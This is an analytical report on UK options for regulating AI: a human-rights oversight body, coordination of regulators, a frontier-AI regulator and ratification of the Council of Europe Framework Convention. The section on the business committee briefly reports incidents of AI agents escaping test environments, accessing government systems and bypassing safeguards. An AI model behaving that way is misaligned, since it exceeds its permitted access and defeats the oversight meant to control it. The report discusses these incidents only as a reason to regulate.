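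Policy Connect gives company boards a larger role than the JCHR does. Under its plan, a board would make the "go/no go" decision on a high-risk system, whereas the JCHR's plan would require a regulator's approval. The board could first test the system in a regulatory sandbox, where a company tries out a product under controlled conditions. As Policy Connect points out, these tests could help remove bias and show an organisation where it might be legally liable. However, they would do less to restrain a board that wanted to go ahead anyway.

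### A regulator for frontier models

In October 2026 the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee began a long inquiry into AI. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic gave evidence on the first day and said they had left over safety concerns. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind then responded. The committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) quotes its chair, the Labour MP Liam Byrne, as saying that companies must not have the freedom "to unleash dangers they cannot control".

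The committee published its first report five weeks later. In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), MPs point to recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards. They identify ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety:

- Nobody has defined which harms are unacceptable or how much risk is too much.
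- No official body has a statutory power to demand access to a model.
- Nobody has to verify a company's safety claims independently.
- Controls on how companies train, contain and use a model before releasing it are insufficient.
- Companies do not have to provide evidence of safety before release.
- They do not have to report serious incidents.
- No official body has the power to restrict or halt deployment.
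- Safeguards are too weak for releases that nobody can reverse, such as open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep.
- People lack adequate ways to hold companies liable and obtain redress.
- Whistleblowers have too little protection.

Closing most of these gaps would require a regulator with legal powers, which the AI Security Institute (AISI) lacks. The committee's findings therefore suggest a need for a frontier-AI regulator separate from AISI.

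There is a good case for keeping AISI separate from the regulator. The committee says that voluntary cooperation and access to talent have made AISI's work possible, and wants to protect both. Developers may be less open with researchers who can also fine them, and some researchers may not want to become inspectors. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes AISI as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. The main drawback of separation is that the regulator would need staff who can evaluate frontier models, and few people can. It would probably have to rely on AISI's tests or compete with AISI for staff.

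The need for controls before release became clearer at the end of November, when Byrne asked the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, about AI systems that help to build their successors. Burnham read from a letter he had just received from AISI. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces the passage, in which AISI says that "AI companies are now using AI to build their next models" and that there is evidence this is speeding up development, though how far this will go is highly uncertain. A developer can use a model this way for months without selling it, so a regulator whose powers began at release would intervene too late.

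The two committees seem to disagree about who should decide how much risk is acceptable. Sobel wants the regulator to set policy. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says such decisions must ultimately rest with the government, which answers to Parliament. The second view is more persuasive for catastrophic risks, because halting a frontier model could affect national security and relations with the United States. It is less persuasive for human rights, because the government uses many of the systems that people complain about.

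The business committee does not think a regulator would be enough. It suggests five approaches that could work together: targeted legislation and regulation, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention on AI safety. The digital rights framework would include protections and remedies, so the committee's work also overlaps with the JCHR's.

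### The campaigners' minimum demands

On 1 December 2026, with the government's reply to the JCHR overdue, campaigners published a letter to the Prime Minister. The signatories of Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) come from ten organisations, including JUSTICE, Big Brother Watch, Privacy International and the Public Law Project. They asked for an AI Bill that at a minimum

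- places mandatory obligations on organisations across the AI lifecycle,
- bans AI that is fundamentally incompatible with human rights,
- guarantees an independent oversight body with enough capacity, power and resources to hold organisations to account,
- ratifies the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, and
- contains no exemptions that would weaken the protection of rights.

The letter is best read as support for the JCHR's plan. The signatories do not set out a separate design for the oversight body or explain how the body would share work with the EHRC or Ofcom. Their demand for adequate resources probably reflects the EHRC's experience. Stephenson told the JCHR that the EHRC's budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012 while its responsibilities had grown.

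The demand for no exemptions may be the hardest to meet. The Framework Convention allows countries to exempt activities that protect national security, so a government could ratify it and still fall short of what the campaigners want.

### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Main problem | Legal basis | Main functions | Relation to existing regulators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JCHR's AI oversight body | Harm to human rights, mostly from systems in everyday use | AI Bill | Takes concerns, monitors harms, sets codes, imposes sanctions | Central body alongside them; division of work still to settle |
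| Lord Holmes's AI Authority | Scattered responsibility and voluntary principles | Private member's bill, with regulations made by a minister | Coordinates regulators, finds gaps, monitors systemic risks | Aligns their work and leaves most enforcement to them |
| Policy Connect's National AI Centre | Gaps and overlaps between regulators | Statute | Convenes regulators, checks their plans, fills gaps | Leads them, possibly through a statutory DRCF |
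| Frontier-AI regulator (business committee) | Catastrophic risk from the most capable models | New legislation | Would use powers over model access, safety evidence, incident reports and deployment | Separate from AISI, which would keep testing and researching |
| Joint letter's oversight body | Harm to human rights and lack of accountability | AI Bill | Holds organisations to account | Not specified |

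Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government is struggling to agree on how far AI rules should go and which risks they should address.

### Could one body do all three jobs?

Protecting people's rights, coordinating regulators and controlling frontier models are quite different kinds of work.

A rights regulator would have to oversee a very large number of deployers. Ofcom estimates that it regulates around 150,000 services for online safety alone, and many more organisations than that could use AI to make decisions about people. The regulator would need lawyers who know equality and data-protection law, statisticians who can test for bias, and staff to handle complaints. A frontier regulator would supervise a small number of developers, most of them foreign. It would need secure facilities and engineers who can evaluate models, and it would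 sometimes have to act within hours.

A coordinator could be much smaller, but it would need other regulators to trust it. They might share less with it if it also competed with them for cases and funding.

Combining the three would also create conflicting priorities. If a frontier model broke out of a test environment, the head of a combined body would rightly move staff to deal with it, and complaints about CV software would wait. Frontier incidents could happen often enough to make such delays normal, and the people the JCHR wants to protect would lose out. Secrecy might also be a problem, because details of a dangerous model may need to stay confidential, while a person challenging a decision needs as much information as possible.

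There are also arguments for a single regulator. Many everyday products run on frontier models, so separate regulators for the two would want information from the same developers. Technical experts are scarce, and one employer could use them more efficiently than two. Large regulators can also do several jobs. Ofcom handles broadcasting, telecoms, post and online safety, and Breeze said that people see it differently depending on their perspective.

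One body could probably protect rights and coordinate other regulators, since both jobs involve the same systems and many of the same organisations. Frontier risk fits less well with those jobs. If Parliament put it in the same body, a separate budget and statutory duty for that work would be sensible, so that one crisis did not use up everyone's time. If Parliament created two bodies, it would have to let them share confidential information. Otherwise, engineers testing a frontier model for dangerous capabilities might find that it was biased against disabled people and have no lawful way to tell the rights regulator.

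Legal Futures' *Peers call for national body to regulate use of AI* describes an earlier, narrower House of Lords proposal for a national body that would deal only with AI in the justice system. Baroness Hamwee, who chaired the committee behind it, now sits on the JCHR. Such a body could get to know policing and the courts very well, but it would not help benefit claimants or job applicants. Its rules might also cover a facial recognition product when the police used it but not when a supermarket did.

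### What the regulators told the JCHR

Regulators are often reluctant to see another regulator created in their field. At the February hearing, the EHRC, the ICO (now the Information Commission) and Ofcom leaned towards better coordination but did not reject a new body.

Breeze was the most open to a new body. He said that if there were a coordinating body, Ofcom would be keen for it to delegate matters within Ofcom's expertise. Stephenson said AI is "not one thing", since it ranges from live facial recognition to general-purpose chatbots, and that existing regulators were already working on it. She thought the government should first fund them properly, including for joint work, but accepted that there might be gaps. William Malcolm did not give a view on a single regulator when Chakrabarti raised the idea, but later said the ICO would want any oversight body under the Framework Convention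 to be independent.

All three had an interest in the answer, because a new regulator might take over some of their work or funding. They also know better than most people what that work involves. Stephenson's point about money is hard to dismiss, because if ministers will not pay for the EHRC to use its existing powers fully, they could easily underfund a new body too.

Stephenson's own example shows why money might not be enough. HMRC had tried to find people who were still claiming child benefit after leaving the UK. In 63% of cases, she said, the people had not left permanently. Some had flown out and come back over the land border from the Republic of Ireland, and others had never taken their flights. The EHRC could look into discrimination, and the data-protection regulator could check whether the records were accurate, but no regulator is responsible for checking that automated decisions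 about benefits are sound. She accepted that areas like social security might need additional regulation or support.

### The medicines analogy

Chakrabarti compared AI to pharmaceuticals, another big business that creates jobs and can do both enormous good and a lot of damage. Medicines also raise questions of privacy and human rights, she said, but nobody would consider leaving them to general regulators alone.

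The analogy with medicines works well for some AI systems. A company that wants to sell a medicine has to show that it is safe and effective for a particular purpose, and the regulator then monitors it for side effects. A CV-scoring tool also has a particular purpose, so an independent laboratory could run it on thousands of sample applications and compare the results for different groups. Testers can similarly measure how often facial recognition software misidentifies people. In both cases it is much cheaper for one regulator to test the product once than for every employer or police force to do so.

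Testing before release, as with medicines, works less well for general-purpose models. A manufacturer has to name the conditions its medicine treats, but someone can use the same language model to write a poem, assess a benefit claim or find a weakness in a bank's software. Nobody could test all those uses in advance. Developers also change their models often, whereas the chemical in a tablet stays the same. A frontier regulator could still test for a few very dangerous capabilities, but it would learn little from those tests about whether the model was fair to job applicants.

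Medicines do not have a single regulator either. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency decides whether a company may sell a drug. Other bodies inspect hospitals and discipline doctors who prescribe badly. So the analogy is a good argument for a specialist regulator of AI products, but not for one that also replaces the regulators of the places where people use those products.

The rival comparison, between AI and electricity, leads to a similar arrangement. Every workplace uses electricity, and the bodies responsible for hospitals, factories and schools deal with many of its risks. But the companies that supply it have their own regulator, Ofgem, and manufacturers of electrical appliances must follow safety rules before they sell them. Breeze's argument that sector regulators understand their sectors is a strong reason to leave the use of AI with them, but little reason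 to leave its development without a regulator.

### What the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum has done

If coordination is enough, the DRCF should provide some of the best evidence of it. The forum's five priorities include protecting people online, supporting innovation and growth, and anticipating future developments.

When Sobel asked Breeze and Malcolm how far the forum had achieved its objectives, they described its activities. It has run an advice service for companies (the AI and Digital Hub) and held a well-attended event in Westminster on responsible AI. Malcolm also mentioned a new Thematic Innovation Hub and a call for evidence on AI agents, which let companies raise issues with all the member regulators at once.

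This work is useful, and can save a good deal of time for a start-up that would otherwise have to ask four regulators the same question. But neither witness gave an example of the forum stopping a harmful system or helping a person to get redress. Ofcom and the ICO were working as a pair on Grok, probably the most urgent case at the time. The forum has no enforcement powers, so it would be unfair to blame it for not enforcing the law, but its record suggests that a voluntary forum mostly helps regulators and companies, and helps the people affected by AI only indirectly.

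The forum's size is also a problem. Breeze said its members were ready to add others if they spotted a gap, but that four was "about right" because a larger group is harder to coordinate. A forum of four leaves out most of the regulators whose remit relates to AI, including the EHRC and the medicines regulator. If a voluntary forum struggles to grow beyond four, it cannot coordinate the whole system. A statutory coordinator with the power to call meetings, request information and settle disputes might manage a larger group. This is the best argument for Holmes's authority or Policy Connect's centre.

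### Duplication and duties nobody owns

The main objection to a new regulator is that it would duplicate the work of others. The Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the Prime Minister on ethical standards, considered the question in 2020, and most contributors to its review thought a single AI regulator was impractical. According to Legal Futures' *Standards committee backs AI "regulatory assurance body"*, the committee concluded that a new regulator "would inevitably overlap with existing regulatory bodies" and that the UK did not need one.

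The same committee doubted that regulators could cope with AI without guidance from a central body. It supported the government's plan to give the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an advisory body inside government, a statutory basis that would protect its independence. The plan was never carried out. The government renamed the centre in 2024, and it became a unit of the science department. This is probably a warning for people who prefer coordination to a regulator, because ministers can easily change or drop a coordinator that has no basis in law.

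Overlap with existing regulators is a drawback of adding an AI regulator. Suppose a company sells a chatbot as a friendly companion, but many users treat it as a therapist. Breeze said this kind of case would need some teasing out. The Information Commission could investigate how the company handles users' health data, and the Competition and Markets Authority could investigate its advertising. Ofcom might also have a role if users can share the chatbot's output. With an AI regulator as well, the company could face four requests for similar documents and four slightly inconsistent sets of guidance.

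The same chatbot could also fall into a gap between regulators. Software usually counts as a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. This company says it sells companionship, so the medicines regulator might have no role. The other regulators could all do their jobs properly without any of them checking whether the chatbot gives dangerous advice to a suicidal adult.

Gaps in regulation are probably worse for human rights than duplication. Companies notice duplication, and they have lawyers and trade associations to help them complain about it. People harmed because of a gap may not know that AI was involved, and they have no regulator to complain to.

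A new body could widen some gaps. The EHRC, short of money, might stop taking AI cases, assuming the new regulator would handle them. The new regulator, with a long queue, might send discrimination cases back to the EHRC. Parliament could guard against this by requiring the regulators to agree, within a fixed time, which of them would lead each shared case. If they failed to agree, the oversight body could decide, and it would have to take any case within its remit that no other regulator accepted. It could also share the chatbot maker's documents with the other regulators, so that the company had to produce them only once.

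## Which harms, organisations and places the body would cover

Parliament would have to decide which harms a new regulator covers, which organisations owe duties, which activities are exempt, and how far the regulator's authority extends abroad and across the four nations of the UK.

Some of the answers are in the Framework Convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, a treaty that the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in September 2024. The Council of Europe is the 46-country organisation behind the European Convention on Human Rights, and is separate from the EU. The UK signed the Framework Convention that month but has not ratified it, so it does not yet bind the UK. According to Rijo, the JCHR wants the AI Bill to give the Framework Convention full effect.

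### Which rights the body would protect

The Joint Committee on Human Rights concentrates on equality, privacy and the right to an effective remedy. This focus is sensible because the best-documented harms involve these rights, but a body limited to them would miss some serious cases. It would also fall short of the Framework Convention, because Article 4 covers human rights in general, as international and domestic law define them.

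Ellen Lefley of JUSTICE told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that police had used face-matching software for over a year before the Home Office released evidence of its errors, and that the software misidentifies black women far more often than white women. The police do not have to tell the people they arrest whether they used it. An equality regulator could investigate the disparity, but a white man arrested after a false match also loses his liberty and probably has no discrimination claim.

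AI evidence can also put the right to a fair trial at risk. Lefley said courts already consider evidence from AI forensic tools and from consumer devices such as fitness trackers. She cited the Post Office scandal, in which courts convicted sub-postmasters using evidence from a faulty accounting system, as a sign that defendants cannot properly challenge computer evidence. An oversight body could test forensic products before prosecutors rely on them. It should not review judges' decisions, because that is the job of the appeal courts and Article 5 of the Framework Convention protects judicial independence.

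Freedom of expression is harder to include because a regulator with power over lawful posts could itself threaten free speech. The oversight body could cover AI systems that wrongly remove what people say or make it hard to find, without deciding which opinions are acceptable. Even then, it would need a clear agreement with Ofcom.

A body that covered only rights under the European Convention on Human Rights could struggle to act on unfair treatment at work, because workers' rights come mostly from employment statutes. The Convention protects privacy at work and trade union membership, but contains no general right to fair treatment by an employer. The JCHR heard that AI systems flag workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. If warehouse software treated every toilet break as idleness, for example, and affected workers of all backgrounds equally, they may have no discrimination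 claim, and data-protection law might help only a little.

The body should probably cover all the rights in the Human Rights Act, plus a list of equality and employment rights. Courts treat many welfare benefits as property under the European Convention, so this would also cover mistakes like HMRC's over child benefit. However, the body's work would overlap more with that of other regulators and tribunals. A short list of rights would be easier to administer, but people would again have to work out which right was at stake before they knew where to complain.

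### Breach, risk or harm to a group

The Bill also has to say when the body could act. If it could act only after a breach of existing law, companies would know what could trigger action, but the body would usually act too late to prevent harm. It could also rarely act against private developers, because few existing duties apply to them.

A test based on risk would allow earlier action. Article 16 of the Framework Convention takes this approach, requiring states to have measures for identifying and reducing risks throughout a system's life, in proportion to how severe and likely the harm is. Louise Hooper, a barrister, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that a risk-based approach means "regulating backwards", because regulators list the uses they know to be dangerous and then wait for new ones to cause harm. She thought a rights-based approach might work better. This is a good criticism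 of a fixed list of high-risk uses, but it applies less to a general duty to look for risks to people's rights, which would cover a new product from the day it appeared.

Some harms are visible only across a group, and the Joint Committee on Human Rights wants transparency rules to cover effects on groups and communities as well as individuals. But a gap between groups does not show what a company should do about it. In the CV example, the tool put forward 540 of 2,000 applicants, of whom 450 were white and 90 were black. To equalise the rates without changing the total, the retailer would have to move 45 places from white to black applicants, putting forward 27% of each group (405 white and 135 black). Correcting the scores would be right if the tool had been scoring black applicants too low, but if the retailer lowered the pass mark for black applicants without finding out why the rates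 differed, it would probably be discriminating against white applicants.

Hooper said developers can design a system for individual fairness or group fairness, but very rarely for both. A large gap in selection rates is therefore a good reason to open an investigation, but does not justify a fine on its own.

Parliament could attach different consequences to different legal tests. A company would have to test its system and keep records if the system posed a foreseeable risk to rights. The body could investigate if there was an unexplained gap between groups. It could impose a penalty only if it found that the company had broken a legal duty, which might include the duty to test.

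### How duties could reach private companies

The Human Rights Act does not bind most private developers, but Parliament can impose duties on them directly, as it did on private employers in the Equality Act. The Joint Committee on Human Rights recommends a duty of due diligence for everyone who designs, develops or deploys an AI system, which varies with their role in the supply chain and the seriousness of the risk.

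Hooper suggested another way to reach developers, which is to write human rights requirements into public procurement contracts. This could begin quickly and would suit police software, but it would not cover private retailers, and an affected person could not normally enforce the contract. Parliament could also extend the Human Rights Act to AI companies. This would give people direct claims against them, but a duty to respect private life would give engineers little practical guidance. Specific duties in an AI Bill look more useful than either approach.

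Lefley compared AI to knives. The law bans the manufacture of some knives, restricts who can buy others, and punishes people who carry or use them unlawfully. Each person in the chain answers for their own part. For the CV tool, the duties might look like this:

| Company | What it controls | Possible duty |
|---|---|---|
| Developer in California | Training data and model design | Test for foreseeable harms and tell vendors about the model's limits |
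| UK vendor | Scoring method and results from all customers | Compare selection rates between groups, then correct or withdraw a biased tool |
| UK retailer | Choice of tool, pass mark and human review | Check the vendor's evidence, monitor its own results and tell applicants |

This follows the JCHR's principle that responsibility should lie with whoever is best able to prevent the harm. It also stops the retailer from blaming the vendor for a pass mark the retailer chose.

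Real supply chains are more complicated. If the retailer retrains the tool on its own staff records, it becomes partly a developer and should take on some of a developer's duties. A software update may add AI scoring to a human resources system that had none when the retailer bought it, which Hooper described as AI "by default". The vendor should have to tell customers before switching on such a feature. If a recruiter pastes CVs into a consumer chatbot without telling anyone, the employer should count as the deployer, because it can train and supervise its staff, while the chatbot's developer may not know that anyone is using it to hire people.

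Small companies will object to the cost of complying. Grading duties by risk would help those that make low-risk products, such as party-planning apps, but a company of two people can sell a tool that screens 100,000 applicants. Being small is a good reason for a company to get free guidance and testing, but not an exemption.

A Bill that covered only the largest developers would leave out most of this chain. The government promised in July 2024 to seek legislation on "the most powerful artificial intelligence models", as Rijo recounts. Depending on the threshold, that might have covered the developer in California, but it would not have covered the vendor or the retailer.

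### Policing, immigration, defence and national security

Governments usually want exemptions for the activities where the state has most power over people, and the Framework Convention allows some. Under Article 3, it does not apply to national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, though those activities must still comply with international human rights law and respect democratic institutions.

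The Framework Convention has no equivalent exemption for policing or immigration. According to its explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), regular law enforcement stays in scope as long as national security is not at stake. The report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, but it fits the text well on this point. The report also lets states take account of the particular features of policing, migration and border control. The UK could therefore ratify the treaty and write special rules for the police, but a complete exemption would be hard to defend.

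There are respectable arguments for exempting the police and intelligence agencies. If a police force disclosed exactly how its fraud or surveillance software worked, criminals could learn to avoid it. Officers looking for a kidnapped child cannot wait weeks for approval. Intelligence agencies already answer to specialist bodies, including the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, whose staff have the clearance to see secret material. A new AI regulator would have to build that capacity from scratch.

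However, people cannot refuse to be policed the way they can refuse to use a shopping app, and secrecy makes them less likely to discover mistakes in policing. Hooper argued that governments tend to try AI first on people with no power, and should instead start with those who have the power to complain.

The Home Office's record on immigration control is a reason to be wary of broad exemptions. The department used a tool that graded visa applicants red, amber or green partly by nationality, and dropped it in 2020 when campaigners took it to court. In 2021 the Court of Appeal ruled that an exemption from data-protection rights for immigration control was unlawful because it lacked the necessary safeguards. The government rewrote the exemption, and the courts found the new version unlawful too. Immigration officials may still need to keep some information secret, but both cases suggest that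 the Home Office is not a good judge of how much.

It would be better to exempt particular activities than whole organisations. If MI5 uses software to sift job applications, the risk of bias is much the same as at a retailer. A developer that sells the same facial recognition product to the police, MI5 and supermarkets should have to test it whoever the customer is. The explanatory report supports this approach, saying that the security exemption applies only as far as an activity relates to national security, and that systems with other uses stay in scope for those uses.

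For policing and immigration, the body could have security-cleared inspectors and publish its findings without operational details. In an emergency, a force could use a system first and justify it afterwards. For national security, a minister could certify that an activity was exempt, and a tribunal could review the certificate, as already happens under data-protection law. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner could then independently oversee AI in the exempt activities, which the body would not cover.

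Article 3 also exempts research on systems that nobody has yet made available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights. The exception matters because tests can affect real people, as when a police force tries out facial recognition on shoppers. If the Bill exempted all research, the regulator also could not act in time to prevent escapes from test environments like those the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reports.

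### Developers outside the UK

Most of the largest AI developers are foreign, so a body that could regulate only UK companies would leave out much of the supply chain. Some UK laws already apply to foreign companies. Data-protection law covers those that offer goods or services to people in the UK or monitor their behaviour here. The Online Safety Act covers foreign services that have many UK users, target the UK or pose a serious risk to people here.

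Neither test fits the developer in California very well, because the developer offers nothing to the job applicants and does not monitor them. It sells a model to a vendor, which sells a tool to a retailer. An AI Bill could instead cover any developer that supplies a model for systems used on people in the UK, provided the developer knew of that use or should have expected it. This condition would protect a student in Brazil who posts a small model online and never hears that a British company has adopted it.

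Whether the body covers a case should probably depend on where the affected person is. A company could otherwise escape the law by running its software on a server in another country. William Malcolm told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that with AI agents it can be hard to see where in the supply chain a decision happens, or even whether it happens in the UK.

Establishing a regulator's jurisdiction over a foreign company can take years. In 2022 the ICO fined Clearview AI, an American company that built a face-search database from images on the internet, about £7.5 million. Clearview argued that UK data-protection law did not apply because its customers were foreign police and security agencies, and it initially won. In October 2025, more than three years after the fine, the Upper Tribunal ruled that the ICO did have jurisdiction. A Bill that specified which developers it covered might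 avoid some of this litigation.

Fines can be hard to collect. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom told the JCHR that large technology companies have staff and investments in the UK and want access to its market. He thought smaller, riskier companies with no stake in the country were the harder problem. In October 2025 Ofcom fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring its requests for information, and 4chan's lawyer said it would not pay.

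Parliament could require foreign developers of high-risk systems to appoint a representative in the UK, as foreign makers of medical devices must. The representative would receive official notices and could share liability. If a developer refused to cooperate, the body could tell UK deployers, such as police forces or retailers, to stop using its systems in high-risk decisions. This would work even if the developer had no UK assets, because the deployers are in the UK. Some developers might, however, withhold their models from the UK as a result.

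Foreign law may help a British oversight body. Janis Wong of the Law Society told the JCHR that UK companies whose systems are used in the EU must comply with the EU's AI Act. Breeze said some online services act on disinformation because of EU law. Developers that already test and document their systems for European regulators could give much of the same evidence to a British regulator.

The Bill should also say whether it protects people abroad. A British company might sell software that helps a foreign government identify protesters, without using it on anyone in the UK. The Bill would cover the sale if it placed duties on UK developers, but not if those duties depended on harm in the UK. The UK body could not easily inspect how a foreign police force used the software, so a check before export might be more realistic.

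### Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland

Responsibility for AI depends on what people use it for, because the devolution statutes do not assign AI as a subject to any one parliament or assembly. Westminster controls data protection throughout the UK. Policing, health and education are devolved in Scotland and Northern Ireland, while Wales controls health and education but not policing. By convention, Westminster does not normally legislate on devolved matters without the devolved legislature's consent. It could probably set UK-wide duties for companies that sell AI products, but rules on how Police Scotland uses those products would normally need the Scottish Parliament's consent.

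The existing rights bodies also cover different parts of the UK. The EHRC covers equality throughout Great Britain but shares human rights work in Scotland with the Scottish Human Rights Commission. Northern Ireland has both an Equality Commission and a separate Human Rights Commission. A UK-wide oversight body would therefore need working agreements with at least four rights bodies.

Northern Ireland also has its own discrimination law. The Equality Act mostly does not apply there, and local law protects political opinion as well as religious belief. This matters for the CV tool, which gave lower scores to certain schools and postcodes, because in Northern Ireland these often indicate whether someone comes from a Catholic or a Protestant background. A developer that had tested the tool only for race and sex could easily miss the problem. But most sizeable private employers in Northern Ireland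 have to record the community background of their staff and job applicants, so they could check the tool for this bias much more easily than an employer in England that had never collected its applicants' ethnicity could check it for ethnic bias.

The Windsor Framework, the UK's agreement with the EU on Northern Ireland's position after Brexit, adds another constraint. In Article 2, the UK promised that leaving the EU would not diminish the rights and equality protections set out in the relevant part of the 1998 Good Friday Agreement. The promise covers protections in six EU equality directives, and Northern Ireland must update its law when they change. The two Northern Irish commissions monitor the promise and can go to court over it.

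This concerns only losses that result from Brexit, so it is not a general right to good AI regulation. But if a new AI law made it easier for employers to justify a biased recruitment tool, that part might be unlawful in Northern Ireland. Parliament would then have to keep stronger protection there or, more simply, extend it to everyone in the UK. The Northern Ireland Human Rights Commissioner sent the JCHR written evidence on how the Windsor Framework relates to AI.

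A sensible division would be for a UK-wide body to assess AI products and for the devolved commissions to lead on discrimination or human rights cases in their own territory. This would avoid having four laboratories test the same software. But the UK-wide body would need staff who know Northern Irish and Scottish law, and the devolved commissions would need a right to request tests and see the results.

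### What ratifying the Framework Convention would require

Ministers can ratify a treaty after laying it before Parliament for 21 sitting days, unless the Commons objects. Ratification would bind the UK internationally, but no one could sue under the treaty in a UK court unless Parliament put the relevant duties into domestic law. Parallel Parliament's *AI Superintelligence Debate* (2026) records Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, asking the government in February when it would ratify the treaty and how it planned to implement it.

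The three regulators told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that ratification would change little for them. Mary-Ann Stephenson of the EHRC understood that the treaty brought existing human rights standards together and added no regulatory powers. Malcolm said it would not materially change the ICO's powers, and Breeze said it left governments considerable discretion. The explanatory report largely supports them, as it says the treaty is not meant to create new human rights and it lets states rely on existing laws.

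But the treaty also requires the existing protections to work when AI is involved. This is how its main articles compare with UK law:

| Article | What it requires | What the UK already has | Likely shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Apply the treaty to public authorities and those acting for them; address the risks from other private organisations | Human Rights Act; equality, data-protection and online-safety law | Private uses of AI that fall outside these laws |
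| 14 | Accessible and effective remedies, with enough information to contest a decision | Courts, regulators and safeguards for automated decisions | Decisions that AI informs but a person makes |
| 15 | Safeguards where AI significantly affects rights; telling people, where appropriate, that they are dealing with a machine | Safeguards for automated decisions | No general duty to disclose a chatbot |
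| 16 | Assess and reduce risks; test before first use where appropriate; consider bans | Data-protection risk assessments; public sector equality duty | Little testing before release; no general process for considering bans |
| 26 | Independent oversight with adequate powers, expertise and resources | EHRC, Information Commission, Ofcom and the devolved commissions | Money, and harms outside every remit |

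Under Article 3, the government can either apply the treaty's principles and duties to private organisations or take "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which it has chosen. The Council of Europe says in its explanatory report that these measures can be administrative or even voluntary. The government could therefore ratify the treaty, cite the Equality Act and some voluntary codes as its measures, and place no new duty on a developer in California. The treaty would be much stronger for public services, where it also covers contractors acting for an authority, such as a company that decides benefit claims for a government department.

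Article 14 probably requires the clearest change. It says people should have enough information to contest decisions "made or substantially informed by" an AI system. If a benefits officer relies heavily on a risk score but is meaningfully involved in the final decision, Article 14 appears to cover the claimant, but the UK's safeguards for automated decisions do not. The duty applies only to systems that could significantly affect human rights, and it leaves states some room over what to disclose. Even so, it is difficult to see how the UK could comply while people have no reliable way to find out whether AI influenced a decision about them.

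The definition of AI could leave some harmful software outside the body's remit. The treaty covers systems that infer from their inputs how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. Its explanatory report contrasts these with simpler software that follows rules written entirely by people. This definition would exclude a plain checklist that rejects every applicant without a degree, and probably the accounting system in the Post Office scandal, even though simple software can do just as much harm to someone's rights. Article 22 allows wider protection than the treaty requires, so Parliament could cover any automated system that makes or substantially informs a significant decision.

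Enforcement of the treaty between states is weak, so much depends on oversight within each country. Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* reports criticism that the treaty lacks enforcement mechanisms and creates loopholes. Each country must report on its progress to a conference of member countries within two years of joining, and periodically after that. The conference can make recommendations and help settle disputes, but it has no power under the treaty to fine a government.

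Article 26 requires each country to "establish or designate one or more effective mechanisms" for that oversight. The UK could comply by designating the EHRC, the Information Commission and the devolved commissions, so the treaty does not oblige it to adopt the JCHR's plan for a single regulator. The overseers must, however, be independent and impartial, and have the powers, expertise and resources for the work. The EHRC would have difficulty meeting the resources requirement because its budget has barely changed since 2012. If ministers chose to designate existing bodies, they would have to fund them properly and give somebody responsibility for the harms that none of them now covers.

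## Powers to approve, inspect and withdraw AI systems

The JCHR wants the oversight body it proposes to have powers over an AI system from design until withdrawal from the market. As Rijo notes, the committee did not draft clauses, so ministers and Parliament would have to settle most of the practical details.

### Sorting systems by risk

Since riskier systems would face stricter rules, the regulator would first have to rate each system's risk. The vendor of the CV-screening tool, for example, might have to tell the regulator what the tool is for, which model it runs on, how many people it scores and what happens to those with low scores. The regulator would then accept or change the vendor's risk rating. It should rate this tool as high-risk, because a low score can stop someone from getting a job. The EU's AI Act also treats recruitment tools as high-risk.

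Vendors would have an incentive to play down what their products do, and many would probably call them "decision support". The regulator should therefore judge a product by how it can affect people, rather than by the vendor's description. Rijo reports that the committee gives "simple administrative tasks" as an example of low-risk use, but software that draws up shift rotas does such a task and can still cut a worker's pay.

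The committee would keep the Act's principles broad and put the detail in codes of practice, which are quicker to revise. Ofcom already takes a similar approach to age checks. Andrew Breeze told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that Ofcom's guidance lists seven methods that can be highly effective, and that Ofcom is open to better ones from industry. A recruitment code could similarly list acceptable ways to test for bias.

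The drawback is less certainty for companies. If the Act said only that they must prevent unjustified discrimination, a vendor might design its tool before the code came out and then find that it had to compare results by ethnicity. Codes can also be slow to appear. The data-protection regulator's code on automated decisions still doesn't seem to exist, ten months after the new rules took effect. Parliament could reduce the uncertainty by naming the main high-risk uses in the Act, such as recruitment, benefits and policing, and leaving only the test methods to codes.

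### What the committee would ban

Rijo reports that the Joint Committee on Human Rights would prohibit subliminal techniques, "emotional inference" and "inappropriate use of profiling or biometric data". The committee found no equivalent prohibitions in UK law. It wants a public consultation on exactly what to ban, and every item on its list would need that consultation.

Subliminal techniques influence people without their noticing, for example with images shown too briefly to register. A ban would have to distinguish them from ordinary advertising, which also works partly on people who aren't paying attention. The EU's ban applies only if the technique materially distorts someone's behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm. A British ban would probably need a similar condition.

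Emotional inference means using software to work out how people feel, often from their faces or voices. In February, Alex Sobel asked William Malcolm of the ICO whether anyone in the UK regulates the use of biometric technology for this. Sobel also asked about AI agents, and Malcolm answered only that part of the question. The EU AI Act bans emotion detection at work and in education, except for medical uses. Its *Recital 44* gives two main reasons: the systems are not very reliable, and employees and students have little power compared with the organisations using them.

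The JCHR's phrase has no such limits. Read literally, it could stop a hospital from using software to spot distress in patients who cannot speak. The CV tool would be unaffected, but it would break either ban if the vendor added video interviews and scored applicants' enthusiasm from their faces.

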